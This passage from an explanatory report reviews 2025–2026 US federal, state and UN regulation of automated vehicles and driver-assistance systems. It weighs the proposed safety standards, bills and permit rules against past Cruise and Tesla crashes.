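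In April 2025 the Transportation Department announced a framework for automated vehicles, with principles to prioritise safety, unleash innovation and enable commercial deployment (The Washington Times, 2025). A broader strategy followed on 3 September 2026. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, explains that this strategy creates no binding obligations and does not change the division between federal and state authority. It confirms, however, that a robotaxi's traffic violation may be evidence of a safety defect. That might have given NHTSA a basis to question Cruise's acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk before anyone was hurt.

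The strategy's most important promise is a standard for how well automated vehicles drive. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says officials aim to finalise requirements, with tests of "behavioral competencies", before President Trump's current term ends. He wants objective standards, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". In September NHTSA was still preparing its first request for public comment, scheduled for October.

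Objective tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, and a test with a dummy beneath the bumper would have caught Cruise's fault. But engineers can tune software to a published test, and regulators can only write tests for dangers they have thought of, while a safety case makes the company look for others.

Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have included independent assessments of companies' safety processes. NHTSA said industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary scheme was not comprehensive enough.

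Driver assistance gets much less attention in these plans. The NTSB recommended in March 2026 that NHTSA write safety regulations for Level 2 systems, but Covington found no response by midyear. Such regulations could have addressed Autopilot directly. NHTSA has also moved to delay by two years a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The rule requires cars to stop on their own for a stationary vehicle ahead from speeds of up to about 50 mph. It might have prevented the Culver City crash, but not a 70 mph collision with a crossing truck.

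The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers of automated driving systems to produce a documented safety case and would create a national database of crashes and mileage, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The database would supply the exposure figures that the Standing General Order lacks. The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

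The House does not appear to have voted on the bill since, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. A larger transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, has safety rules for automated trucks but does not require NHTSA to write any for cars. By mid-November the larger bill had passed only in committee, though the likely new committee chair does not want to start over (Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

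ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a third bill, which would set national standards to keep robotaxis from impeding emergency crews. Pressure to clear the road may be part of why the Cruise car pulled over immediately, so such a standard would need an exception for a car that may have hit someone.

California requires a company seeking a driverless permit to certify, among other things, that its cars can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. Cruise's cars could do this, and on 2 October one was moving to reach that condition when it dragged the woman. In 2025 the DMV proposed revised rules that would require companies to submit a safety case. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Tesla's FSD is outside the permit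 system when a driver supervises it.

In Texas, where companies vouch for their own vehicles, Austin's role is largely limited to coordination and emergency preparation, according to Axios. By September 2026, the city had also recorded ten incidents or complaints about Tesla's automated vehicles, seven of them safety concerns. They included a car running a flashing red light and another driving the wrong way. In the latest, a pedestrian reported that an empty robotaxi had come so close that they expected it to hit them.

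**United Nations regulations.** Many countries, including European Union members, approve cars under UN regulations that the United States does not apply. Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is looking at the road and to warn a driver who looks away for more than about five seconds. The system must also detect when it has reached its limits, and manufacturers may not describe it in misleading ways. These rules would have addressed most of the assumptions in Tesla's argument, but a warning after five seconds would have come almost too late at Delray Beach, where Autopilot was on for only about ten seconds.

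Regulation No. 157 covers a kind of Level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane on motorways. The regulation normally requires the system to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, far longer than drivers had in the FSD crashes in poor visibility. It does not apply to FSD, whose driver is supposed to be watching already.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved a global regulation for automated driving systems, with American support. It requires a safety case and audits of how the company manages safety. Under such a rule, a reviewer outside Cruise could have questioned the pull-over before the cars carried passengers. Covington notes that NHTSA would have to go through its own rulemaking before the regulation applied in the United States, and that the agency has not said what it plans to adopt.
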